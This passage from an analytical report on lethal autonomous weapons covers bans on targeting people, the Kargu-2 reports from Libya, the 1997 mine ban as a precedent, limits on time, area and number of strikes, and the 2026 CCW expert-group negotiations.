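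With better sensors, software may recognise raised hands more reliably than a frightened conscript does. Armies could agree on a signal, such as a coded light, that every autonomous weapon would treat as surrender, but an unconscious soldier could not switch it on. Troops would also be tempted to misuse the signal to cross open ground safely, and their enemy would then be tempted to ignore it. No sensor can resolve the case of the stolen weapons, because it depends on what the thief intends to do with them.

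The reply about places is stronger, because some battlefields contain no civilians and a weapon there would encounter only soldiers. The usual example is the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea, a fenced strip four kilometres wide. South Korean companies have built sentry guns that can detect people at long range. The maker of the Super aEgis II told the BBC in 2015 that the gun's original version could fire by itself, but that customers had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password and then approve the shot.

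Even this zone can contain protected people. North Korean soldiers sometimes defect by walking across it, as one did in August 2024. A defector is an armed or recently armed man in enemy uniform approaching South Korean positions on foot, so to a sensor he looks the same as an infiltrator.

Opponents could choose a narrower task, such as that of a vehicle-mounted gun that fires back within half a second at the muzzle flash of anyone shooting at the vehicle. A person who is firing at soldiers in battle is a lawful target, whether a soldier or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and can hardly surrender in half a second. The task resembles intercepting a missile, since the target profile describes an attack in progress and little can change before the gun fires. The gun could still fire by mistake, for instance at wedding guests shooting into the air as the vehicle drove past, but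 the user could keep it switched off in towns.

This example weakens the claim that every autonomous attack on a person would be unlawful. The ICRC's claim is about the risk of violations in realistic combat, so it allows for a rare exception.

The better answer to the muzzle-flash gun is that, once armies own it, a software change alone would let it fire at people who are running or merely standing about. Commanders under attack would have strong reasons to make the change, and outsiders could not see that they had. A simple ban on a whole category is easier to teach and to check than a permission with conditions. Armies would also lose less under a ban than it may seem, because they could still use the gun if a person approved each shot. They would lose speed and the ability to use the gun under jamming.

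Whether to accept that loss is a political judgement. The argument supports a new prohibition well, but it gives weaker support to the view that existing law already contains one.

A ban on targeting people would not protect everyone from autonomous attack, because tanks and warships have crews. Under the ICRC's proposals, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank with four soldiers inside but could not target a soldier walking beside it. Advocates tend to argue both that no machine should trigger a person's death and that a fighter is harder to identify than a tank. The distinction between people and vehicles looks arbitrary under the first argument and fits only the second.

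### Kargu-2 in Libya and later reports

In 2021, news outlets reported that an autonomous drone had hunted down people in Libya. The claim came from one paragraph in a report by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, dated 8 March 2021. The paragraph concerned fighting in 2020, when forces of the internationally recognised government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar.

The panel wrote that drones and lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down logistics convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. The panel said users had programmed the weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

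The panel's report shows that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack autonomously. The panel did not say that a particular Kargu-2 had selected a particular person in autonomous mode, or that one had killed anybody. Even an autonomous attack on a convoy could have used a target profile of vehicles rather than people. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a reputation to protect, and its own marketing had advertised an autonomous mode.

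Later reports have similar weaknesses. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had attacked Russian vehicles autonomously, on a small scale. This statement is more direct than anything in the Libya report, but it came from the drone's seller, and the targets were again vehicles. The claim about the Russian V2U drone comes from Ukraine, Russia's opponent in the war.

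According to *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026), as of August 2026 experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Such a case would be difficult to confirm, because a drone that struck a soldier autonomously leaves much the same wreckage as one steered by a pilot. The statement also holds only if it excludes anti-personnel mines, which fit the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons and have killed and maimed people for generations.

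Anti-personnel mines are a simple kind of autonomous weapon, and a treaty banning them has existed since 1997. The ICRC leaves them out when it writes that armies use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and that a ban should come before anti-personnel systems exist. It presumably means that armies do not yet use sensor-driven weapons that search for people.

### The 1997 mine ban as a precedent

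The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". States adopted it after deciding that restrictions such as those in the CCW's mine protocol were not enough. About 160 states are parties.

The ban on anti-personnel mines depends on what triggers the explosion. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and it allows a soldier to set off a directional charge by hand when enemies approach. The ICRC wants to draw the same line for autonomous weapons. A sentry gun would be lawful if an operator approved each shot, but unlawful if a human shape were enough to make it fire. The ICRC's proposed text repeats the treaty's phrase about presence, proximity or contact, and adds weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

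States have treated people and equipment differently in other treaties too. They prohibited exploding and expanding bullets because of what they do to the human body, and they also prohibited weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays.

The analogy with mines fails in several places. Much of the horror of mines comes from how long they last. A mine can kill a child twenty years after a war, while a drone runs out of power within a day, although an unexploded warhead may remain. A drone with a camera also has some means of telling a soldier from a child, which a mine's pressure plate lacks, so the claim that the drone is indiscriminate needs more argument.

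The negotiators of the 1997 mine ban also had decades of evidence from surgeons who had treated victims and deminers who had counted mines. Those who want to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons have to rely mostly on predictions. The ICRC would say that this is the best time to act, and it may be right, but a government that expects military benefits from these weapons will find predictions of harm easier to dismiss than evidence of actual injuries.

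A ban on weapons "designed" to attack people would also be hard to verify. An inspector can take a mine apart and see what sets it off, but a drone that attacks trucks may need only new software to attack people. The ICRC's proposal covers use as well as design, which helps after an attack but not before one. Parties to the mine ban have had a small version of this problem, since they disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off.

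The mine ban has also become a weaker political precedent. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had accepted the humanitarian case against mines, but in 2025 they announced that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack, and their withdrawals had taken effect by early 2026. States could leave a ban on autonomous weapons for the same reason, particularly if an enemy outside the treaty was using them. The great majority of parties to the mine ban have stayed, however.

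### How the target limits left the diplomatic text

The CCW's expert group considered limiting autonomous weapons to attacks on objects that are military objectives by nature. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), a briefing note for delegates, records that a paragraph of that draft contained this limit. The group understood the paragraph as a response to the problems that anti-personnel systems pose for distinction. The limit would rule out attacks on soldiers, because they are not objects.

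The wording had changed by the following year. Under paragraph 7E in section III of the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, states would be asked to limit the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "restrict their use to military objects". The paragraph does not include the words "by nature", but the ICRC cites it as an example of a provision that restricts autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

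The ICRC's description is one possible reading of the paragraph, not its actual wording. "Military object" is not a term of Additional Protocol I, which divides objects into civilian objects and military objectives. If the drafters meant military objectives, the bus full of soldiers qualifies and the clause only repeats existing law. If they meant objects of a military kind, the clause excludes the bus and does roughly what the ICRC wants. The second reading fits the word "restrict" better, because it adds a restriction to existing law. A government that disliked the limit would have argued for the first. Under either reading, the clause would not have bound anyone, because it was in a list of measures that states "should" take.

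The December draft contained no explicit ban on targeting people. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants asked for one at an online consultation in January 2026.

The restriction in 7E was in the draft of 18 December 2025, but the ICRC treated it as gone from the draft report of 7 July 2026. In between, delegations revised that part of the text at their March session, and the chair issued another version on 5 June. A likely reason for the removal is that some delegations opposed certain concepts because they were not in existing IHL, a complaint Varella heard in March. Those delegations were mainly objecting to human control, but the same complaint could be made against limiting targets to military objectives by nature, since Article 52(2) also allows attacks on the other three kinds. Pakistan answered at that session that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet present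 challenges, regardless of the wording of older treaties.

In August the ICRC said the two omissions "significantly undermine" the text's effectiveness against the specific risks of these weapons. It proposed a new paragraph 35 bis to ban systems that target people, and a paragraph 36(b) bis to restore the restriction by nature. It did not make its support depend on either addition, and urged states to adopt the text as a basis for negotiations.

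Human Rights Watch took a similar position on 1 September. It wanted the prohibitions to cover systems that target people, but told delegates that this could wait for negotiations. By its account, paragraph 36 still listed the type of target among the operational restrictions. A limit this general lets each state decide which types of target to allow. An army could comply by confining a weapon to "vehicles carrying armed men", which would raise the same problem as the utility truck.

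The chair did not mention either of the ICRC's proposals in his public overview of his 3 September draft or, according to the United Nations transcript, in his summary of the adopted elements a week later. The concessions by the ICRC and Human Rights Watch were reasonable if negotiations were about to start, but in November states gave the expert group two more years instead. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, urged states to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

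## Limits on time, area and number of strikes

Besides restricting the types of target an autonomous weapon may strike, commanders can limit how long it operates, where it searches and how many times it strikes, and they can refuse to use it near civilians. A weapon allowed to strike only tanks can still do a great deal of harm if it searches a whole province for a week. Apart from a few treaty rules on mines and cluster munitions, IHL sets no numerical limits on duration, area or number of strikes.

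### How each limit works

A time limit restricts how much can change after the user has assessed the situation. An officer who sends a drone over a valley at noon may still have an accurate picture of the traffic at one o'clock, but probably not at six. The limit should run from the officer's latest information rather than from the launch. If a patrol last saw the valley at nine, that information is five hours old by the end of a two-hour flight that begins at noon.

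An area limit restricts what the weapon can come across. The area's contents matter more than its size, since 50 square kilometres of desert may hold fewer civilians than one street with a market. The boundary also has to allow for fragments and stray rounds that travel beyond the target. If fragments can kill people 100 metres from an explosion, a search area that ends at a school fence puts the playground within range. In February 1991, the automatic gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released against an Iraqi missile, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*.

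A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm an autonomous weapon can do when it makes errors. A drone whose software mistakes vans for troop carriers can hit only one van under a one-strike cap, but it can hit ten if it carries ten munitions and has no cap. However, the cap does not limit how many people each strike kills. A single strike on a fuel depot beside houses may kill more people than ten strikes on isolated tanks.

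Keeping a weapon away from civilians prevents the most likely error, mistaking a civilian object for a military one, such as a bus for a troop carrier. It does not protect surrendering soldiers, military ambulances or the user's own side.

The ICRC says that changes that could invalidate the user's assessment become more likely and larger as the area grows, the operation gets longer and the situation becomes more fluid. Among other limits, it wants a treaty to allow autonomous weapons only in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

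### A model of exposure

A simple model shows how these limits interact. Suppose that civilian vehicles come into a drone's view at a steady rate of *d* per square kilometre per hour. If the drone searches an area *A* for a time *T*, the number of civilian vehicles it examines is

*n* = *d* × *A* × *T*.

Suppose also that it wrongly strikes any one of them with probability *q*. If its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake with any of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

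1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The following figures use invented values of 0.5 vehicles per square kilometre per hour and an error rate of 1%.

| Search | Vehicles examined | Chance of at least one wrongful strike | Average number of wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² for 2 hours | 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 50 km² for 2 hours | 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 20 km² for 6 hours | 60 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 50 km² for 6 hours | 150 | 78% | 1.5 |

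In this model, halving the area reduces the risk by the same amount as halving the time. To keep the chance of a wrongful strike below about 5%, the drone could examine only five vehicles, for instance by searching 10 square kilometres for one hour. If better software cut the error rate to 0.1%, the risk in the largest search would drop from 78% to 14%, which is lower than the risk in the smallest search with the poorer software. How long the drone can safely search therefore depends on the weapon as well as the place.

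The model assumes that traffic is constant, that the drone examines each vehicle once and that it never runs out of ammunition. It counts only harm from mistaken identity and leaves out harm to people near a real tank.

If the drone meets no tanks, a one-strike cap cuts the average number of wrongful strikes in the largest search from 1.5 to 0.78. The chance of at least one wrongful strike stays at 78%, because the cap still allows the first mistake. If there are tanks in the area, the drone may use its only strike on one of them. Suppose that without a cap it would strike three tanks on average, at random times. A third of all its strikes would then be wrongful, and with the cap, the chance that its one strike hits a civilian vehicle would be about 33%.

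A commander can get around a limit on each weapon by launching more weapons. Five drones that each search a different 20 square kilometres for two hours examine 100 vehicles between them, and the chance of at least one wrongful strike rises from 18% for one drone to 63% for all five. Limits on duration, area and strikes therefore need to apply to the whole operation.

The assumption that errors are independent matters most. Suppose the software's average error rate is still 1%, but all the errors occur on the one day in a hundred when low sun makes it misidentify every vehicle as a target. The chance of a wrongful strike on any flight is then about 1%, whatever the flight's length. But on the bad day, the drone would strike vehicles until it ran out of munitions. Shorter flights and smaller areas do little to reduce the harm from this kind of failure, but a cap on strikes prevents most of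 it.

Keeping the drone away from civilians reduces *d*, and therefore the risk, to zero. But a commander may wrongly believe that an area is empty. If there is a 5% chance that civilians have returned and traffic is back to normal, the risk in the largest search is 5% of 78%, or about 4%. Even imperfect evidence that civilians have left can therefore reduce the risk more than searching a much smaller area for a much shorter time while they are present.

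### Which limits follow from existing law

The ban on indiscriminate attacks already implies some limit on time and area. According to the ICRC, the ban covers weapons whose effects users cannot control in time or space. Letting a munition search an inhabited region indefinitely would be unlawful, because nobody could foresee what it would hit.

The duty to take feasible precautions can require an officer to exclude a particular street. Where civilians are at risk, it also requires commanders to search no more widely or longer than necessary. However, it does not define what area or duration is excessive when the target tanks could be anywhere.

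Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I bans bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives in a town as a single objective. The rule restricts the use of weapons that discriminate poorly, but it does little to limit the size of a search area. For example, an officer might make a whole town the search area because it has an ammunition depot at each end. If the weapon reliably strikes only the depots, it does not bombard the houses between them, so the officer does not appear to break the rule.

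A cap on strikes is harder to derive because IHL sets no maximum number of lawful attacks. If strikes on thirty tanks would all be lawful, IHL does not require the weapon to stop at ten. The ICRC derives a limit on the number of strikes in one operation mainly from proportionality, since the user has to assess each further strike in advance. That is a good reason for a cap when later strikes are hard to foresee. A cap could also be a feasible precaution if a pause after the first strike would let someone check what the weapon had hit.

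A general ban on using autonomous weapons where civilians are present would be new law, because the proportionality rule allows some expected harm to civilians. The ICRC calls the restriction "essential" for assessing strikes in advance, but also asks states to write it into a treaty.

States have adopted similar restrictions for other weapons. The 1907 convention on sea mines forbids laying them off enemy coasts and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons bans air-delivered incendiary attacks on any military objective inside a concentration of civilians. The cluster munitions convention sets a limit of fewer than ten submunitions. These precedents show that states can agree on limits of place and number. They also suggest that the general rules did not imply these limits clearly enough, since states thought them worth writing down.

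A ban that allowed autonomous weapons only where "civilian objects are not present" would, taken literally, rule out almost any inhabited land, because a shed or a power line is a civilian object. The incendiary weapons protocol instead uses "concentration of civilians", which includes towns, villages, camps and columns of refugees. A ban with that wording would have prohibited using the drone near the refugees in the valley, but not near a single farm.

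A ban could also tempt armies to declare an area empty. Civilians who stay behind after a warning, often the old and the sick, keep their legal protection. A commander would need evidence that people had left, not just that a leaflet had told them to.

### The 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report and later work

SIPRI and the ICRC published a joint report in June 2020 on how to put human control into practice. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, summarises it in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. The report describes three types of control and argues that armed forces need a combination of them:

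- **Controls on the weapon's parameters of use** restrict its targets and tasks, limit its operation in time and space, constrain its effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms.
- **Controls on the environment** confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
- **Controls through human–machine interaction** let people supervise the weapon and intervene, and keep its functioning predictable and transparent.

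This classification separates what an engineer can build into a weapon, such as a timer that ends a flight after two hours, from what a commander has to arrange on the ground, such as keeping a road free of buses. Defina adds that decisions during development cannot substitute for control at the point of use. A two-hour limit may be sensible, but the manufacturer chose it years earlier without considering the particular place where the weapon would be used.

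The joint report did not settle how long an autonomous weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover or how many strikes it may carry out. SIPRI followed it with reports on which limits IHL implies (2021), on responsibility for violations (2022) and on what the law permits, prohibits and requires (2023). The ICRC included the same kinds of control in the treaty rules it proposed in 2021. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) compares possible policies, including the scope of the obligations they would create.

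More recent work examines particular situations. UNIDIR's *Field Manual* sets out scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, each with questions about compliance with IHL. Armed forces can use them to test their policies and rules of engagement. UNIDIR (2026) published a compendium of such scenarios in June. This approach suits limits on time and area well, because officers can debate a specific search area and deadline.

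### The clauses on scale and perimeter

According to Digital Watch's summary, the CCW's expert group said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration and scope of its operations.

The more detailed GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 called on states, in section III, paragraph 7B, to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the scale of the operation. Scale included the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the "number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". Paragraph 7E called on states to "limit the operation of LAWS to a defined perimeter".

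Under 7B, limits are a means of controlling effects, so a state could argue that a weapon with well-understood effects needs only loose limits. The perimeter in 7E does not depend on how well the effects are understood. But 7E sets no maximum size, so a line around an entire province would count as a defined perimeter. It is also unclear whether a perimeter may move, as it would have to for a ship whose gun defends the surrounding sea.

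The July 2026 draft probably no longer contained the perimeter clause. The December draft listed five measures, 7A to 7E. The ICRC refers to four in the July draft and says that the target restriction, which it traces to 7E, was no longer there. The July draft's clause on scale still mentioned geographical scope.

The chair's suggestions for the final session then left out the number of engagements. According to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria called the reference to it a concrete safeguard and said deleting it would weaken the package. The ICRC also wanted it restored, noting that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had made the same request. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but thought commanders needed concrete guidance. It described the limit as the number of engagements after which someone must reauthorise the weapon.

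The main military objection to a cap on strikes is that a weapon might stop while lawful targets remain. Norway's version addresses this by allowing more strikes if someone reviews the situation and approves them. Under a cap of three, for example, a drone with a radio link could be cleared for a fourth strike, but one that had lost its link would have to stop after the third.

Delegations also disagreed about how binding the measures should be. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional. Israel wanted to introduce the listed limits with the words "for example". Pakistan preferred mandatory wording, but asked that the text at least not make the measures optional.

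The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no precise maximum for area or time. It interpreted "can" as requiring that users be able to impose the limits, even if they do not always do so. That requirement would be modest but useful, because engineers would have to build weapons that let users limit the time, area and number of strikes, and testers could check that each limit works.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that the paragraph on measures was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarification added to make it operational. When he presented the 2026 elements a week later, the United Nations recorded him mentioning "relevant measures" for exercising control and human judgement, without listing them. Human Rights Watch does not include the number of engagements among the losses it regrets in the final text, but that does not prove that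 states restored it. This report therefore attributes the detailed wording of 7B and 7E to the December draft.

### Fixed limits or the commander's judgement

Soldiers can easily learn a fixed limit, engineers can program it, and investigators can use a flight log to check whether it was followed. A commander relying on judgement instead can take account of the place and time of the attack, but decides under pressure and wants the attack to succeed. Outsiders can also seldom check that judgement.

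As defenders of the present law argue, one fixed figure cannot suit every place. The table below shows how large the differences can be. It uses the exposure model with a 1% error rate and invented densities of civilian objects. Each search in the table carries the same risk of a wrongful strike, about 5%.

| Place | Civilian objects per km² per hour | Search with a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.001 | 1,000 km² for 5 hours |
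| Largely evacuated front line | 0.05 | 20 km² for 5 hours |
| City | 100 | 1 km² for 3 minutes |

Any fixed limits would therefore have to differ by type of weapon and surroundings.

A time limit makes little sense for a ship's automatic gun, because the crew may need its protection for weeks. A strict cap on strikes could leave them defenceless against the last missile in a salvo. The gun's short range already limits the area it can hit. The crew's judgement matters more near ports and under air routes, where they may need to switch off the automatic mode. Banning the gun wherever civilians are present would also cause problems in busy shipping lanes. In January 2024, for example, the American destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away in the Red Sea, one of the world's main trade routes.

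The case for a fixed rule is strongest in cities, because at least one of the strikes a weapon might carry out there will nearly always be unlawful. A ban on weapons that search for targets in populated areas would prevent few lawful attacks, and would spare commanders an assessment that many would get wrong.

Under the ban, an army could shelter from these weapons by moving its tanks into a city, but its opponent could still attack the tanks with weapons that a person aims. The ban should also exempt active protection systems on vehicles. Because these systems can injure bystanders, their users would still have to apply the ordinary rules on attacks.

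Neither approach works well alone on a front line. Most civilians have left, but an unknown number may remain in cellars. The front may also move, so a village the enemy held at noon may contain the attacker's own troops by four o'clock. A six-hour limit would be far too long on a day when refugees are moving, but needlessly short on a road that civilians abandoned months ago.

The best solution is probably to require commanders to set and record limits on time, area and number of strikes before each activation, within fixed maximums for that type of weapon. Investigators could then examine the record, and the maximums would rule out the most reckless choices. Restarting the clock would have to count as a new activation and require a new assessment. Otherwise, an officer could extend a two-hour limit to six hours by restarting the clock twice, without reassessing the area.

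This arrangement has two weaknesses. Commanders may come to treat the maximum as the normal setting. Armies will also want to keep their maximums secret, because an enemy who knows the limit knows how long to hide, and this secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking compliance.

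## Treaty, guidelines or national rules

If states agreed to limit a munition's search for targets to two hours, they would still have to decide what form the rule should take. A treaty would legally bind the states that joined it. A declaration would commit governments politically but not legally, and an order from a defence ministry would apply only to that country's forces. Only some of the open questions about autonomous weapons need a treaty.

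### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | What it can settle | Whom it binds | How states make it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Missing rules, bans, fixed limits | States that consent to it | Consensus, then each state's consent | One state blocks it, or the wording becomes vague |
| Treaty outside the CCW | The same, often in stricter terms | States that join | Willing states negotiate and can vote | Major military powers stay out |
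| Political declaration | Shared practices and aims | Nobody legally | Interested governments endorse it | Governments ignore it |
| Agreed interpretation | Disputed meanings of existing rules | Nobody beyond their existing duties | States or experts agree on a reading | Dissenting states keep their own reading |
| National rules | Detailed thresholds and procedures | One state's own forces | A government or parliament issues them | They stay secret, or the next government changes them |

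A new protocol to the CCW binds only the states that consent to it, and under Article 5 it enters into force six months after 20 states have done so. Russia could therefore let other states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons without joining it. Governments still block protocols they would not join, because a treaty puts pressure on states outside it and its rules can develop into customary law.

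Willing states can also write a treaty without the CCW. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, and Norway announced its own process. Talks opened in Oslo in February 2007, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin 15 months later. The ban on anti-personnel mines came about in a similar way.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore said that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective" without the states that have significant capabilities in the field, according to a United Nations transcript. The record on cluster munitions partly supports Singapore, since the United States stayed outside the treaty banning them and sent some to Ukraine in 2023. But in 2016 the American company Textron stopped making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which scans for vehicles and strikes them, after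 the political climate had made it hard to get exports approved. Stigma therefore had some effect even in a country that never joined the treaty. It would probably have less effect on a drone whose autonomous mode is only a software setting, because buyers and campaigners could not easily tell which drones to avoid.

A political declaration is quicker to make than a treaty. In February 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and by late 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, though not Russia or China. It includes a commitment that armed forces should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration therefore covers deactivation, which no general rule of IHL requires, but it is not legally binding.

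An agreed interpretation is suitable when states dispute what a rule means, for example whether Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires someone to keep watching a weapon after activation. The Montreux Document of 2008 is a useful model. Switzerland and the ICRC led the work, and 17 states, including the United States and China, agreed on a text that restates existing law on private military companies and lists good practices. A similar text on autonomous weapons could not ban their use against soldiers, because existing law permits attacks on soldiers.

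An interpretation of a treaty carries the most legal weight when all the treaty's parties accept it. The CCW's parties would be the wrong group to interpret Additional Protocol I, because the two treaties have different members. The United States, India and Israel, for example, are parties to the CCW but not to Additional Protocol I.

National rules can be the most detailed. A defence ministry can set the number of drones per operator or a maximum search time, and revise either figure when the software improves. But national rules do not restrain an enemy, and armies keep many of them secret. At the September meeting, India proposed that states use the expert group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home, and the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges would show what careful armies do, but an army with lax rules could stay silent.

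States can combine these instruments. Switzerland is open to a mixture of legally and politically binding parts, and Norway wants practical guidelines alongside prohibitions and regulations. A mixture makes sense because only a treaty can ban a type of target for all its parties or require that someone be able to stop a weapon. Error rates and search times would fit better in a technical annex that states can amend easily, and details such as staffing in national rules.

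### What consensus does to wording

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes if no party formally objects. Each delegation compares the text with having no text, and may accept one it dislikes. This helps governments that are content with the present law, because they lose little if the talks fail and can hold out for changes. A government that badly wants new rules has to accept a weaker version.

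Even a small chance of objection matters when there are so many parties. If each of the CCW's 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a clause, the chance that none would object is only about 28% (0.99^128 ≈ 0.28). Objections are not actually independent, because allies coordinate and most delegations let clauses pass, but the calculation shows why long, specific texts are difficult to adopt.

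When negotiators cannot agree on a clause, they usually delete it or find words that each side can read differently. One government can read "control and human judgement", for example, as requiring supervision during the attack, while another can read it as allowing a decision made entirely before launch. Both can therefore accept the phrase without agreeing about supervision.

The rule can also block weak agreements. In 2011 the United States and several other military powers backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed others. About 50 states opposed it because the 2008 convention was stricter, and the proposal failed.

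Supporters of consensus say it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. South Korea and Japan both made this argument in September. It is a good reason to start in the CCW, but its strength depends on those powers eventually accepting specific terms. Digital Watch dates the first mandate for talks on autonomous weapons to 2013, and the CCW's parties have not restricted a type of weapon since 1996, when they revised the protocol on mines.

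### From guiding principles to a set of elements

The CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, after three years of informal meetings and the creation of the expert group. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not limit how long a weapon may operate or what it may strike.

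In the expert group's 2023 report, states agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and they listed limits on targets, duration and scope as ways of complying. Governments were meanwhile proposing different kinds of instrument. In 2023 fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft "Protocol VI" (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others proposed a rival set of draft articles, whose title describes their prohibitions and other measures as based on existing IHL (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

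In November 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate that both camps could accept. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ..." (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Netherlands and You) that this was its first three-year mandate and that the parties had hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025.

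The work took the full three years and 30 days of formal meetings. In den Bosch circulated a first draft in 2024, and delegations revised it until they adopted the final report on 4 September 2026. When he presented the report a week later, he said it was not any single delegation's preferred outcome.

### The legal status of the 2026 elements

The 2026 elements are conclusions in an expert group's report, not a treaty that states sign or ratify. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so states could still reopen any paragraph after endorsement.

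The clause about not prejudging the instrument's nature means that a government could accept the elements without agreeing that they should become law. In September, Norway pointed out that the group had been asked for elements *of an instrument*, which in its view made an instrument the obvious next step. Israel replied, in effect, that states should view the outcome as not prejudging the nature of the recommendations. Both readings are fair, because the mandate assumed that some instrument might follow, but that instrument could be a political declaration.

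Delegations argued at length over the choice of verbs. In a treaty, "shall" creates an obligation. In a non-treaty document, "must" usually restates an existing duty, and "should" makes a recommendation. Ukraine's proposal on automation bias, for example, would have replaced "should" with "must".

The choice of verb in a non-binding text can have legal consequences later. Customary law depends partly on what states believe the law requires, and a government's acceptance of the word "must" could be evidence of that belief. If a state accepted that armies "must" reduce automation bias and later assigned forty drones to one operator, critics could cite that acceptance to argue that it had broken an existing duty.

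Türkiye tried to prevent this by stating on 4 September that "must" reflects only existing obligations. The statement protects Türkiye from an argument based on its acceptance of the text. It does not represent the views of the other delegations, whose silence could mean agreement, indifference or a wish to finish the meeting.

States also differ over what the agreed result includes. Colombia and Ireland treat the chair's 4 September statement on how to read the definition of autonomous weapons as part of the basis for future work. Because the statement is not in the definition itself, a government that dislikes it can say it never agreed to the statement.

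### What the last week removed

The final text is thinner than the chair's draft of 5 June. At the September meeting, delegations named several provisions that had disappeared:

- References to the predictability, reliability and traceability of autonomous weapons, which Brazil said had been in every earlier version.
- A ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.
- Legal reviews of weapons after modification.
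- A requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets.
- References to ethical perspectives.

The group made some of these cuts in the last day before it adopted its report on 4 September. The draft of 3 September still included a call for weapons to be "adequately" reliable, predictable and traceable.

Austria said a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, after three years of work on the text. Late changes work under consensus because other delegations have no time to bargain over them and must choose between a reduced text and none. Brazil objected that the result falls short even of existing IHL, because the law already prohibits weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit.

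Despite the deletion, the prohibition remains in Additional Protocol I and customary law, and Panama insisted that any reading of the elements must be consistent with existing obligations. The deletion is weak evidence that states do not accept a separate duty to *anticipate* effects, because delegations drop clauses for many reasons, including a wish to finish negotiations, but a government might still cite it later.

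The United States and the ICRC disagreed about how to address these omissions. The United States wanted experts to keep working on the unresolved questions, with more sessions each year and perhaps subgroups on particular issues. The ICRC said states could settle the questions during treaty negotiations and should not use them as a reason for delay. The ICRC is right that negotiators can resolve technical questions, but Russia sees no case for new restrictions, and more expert work is unlikely to change that.

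### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during a single week in March. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them. By the middle of the Review Conference in November, the campaign's figure had reached 98, announced under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes these states as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a looser test than the title suggests. The campaign also has a stake in the count, but the number is large enough that a stricter count would probably not change the overall picture.

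The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with an argument about procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations, such as the European Union, speak. Russia did object, and the dispute disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The five-day conference decides by consensus, even on how to begin, so procedural disputes can easily delay it.

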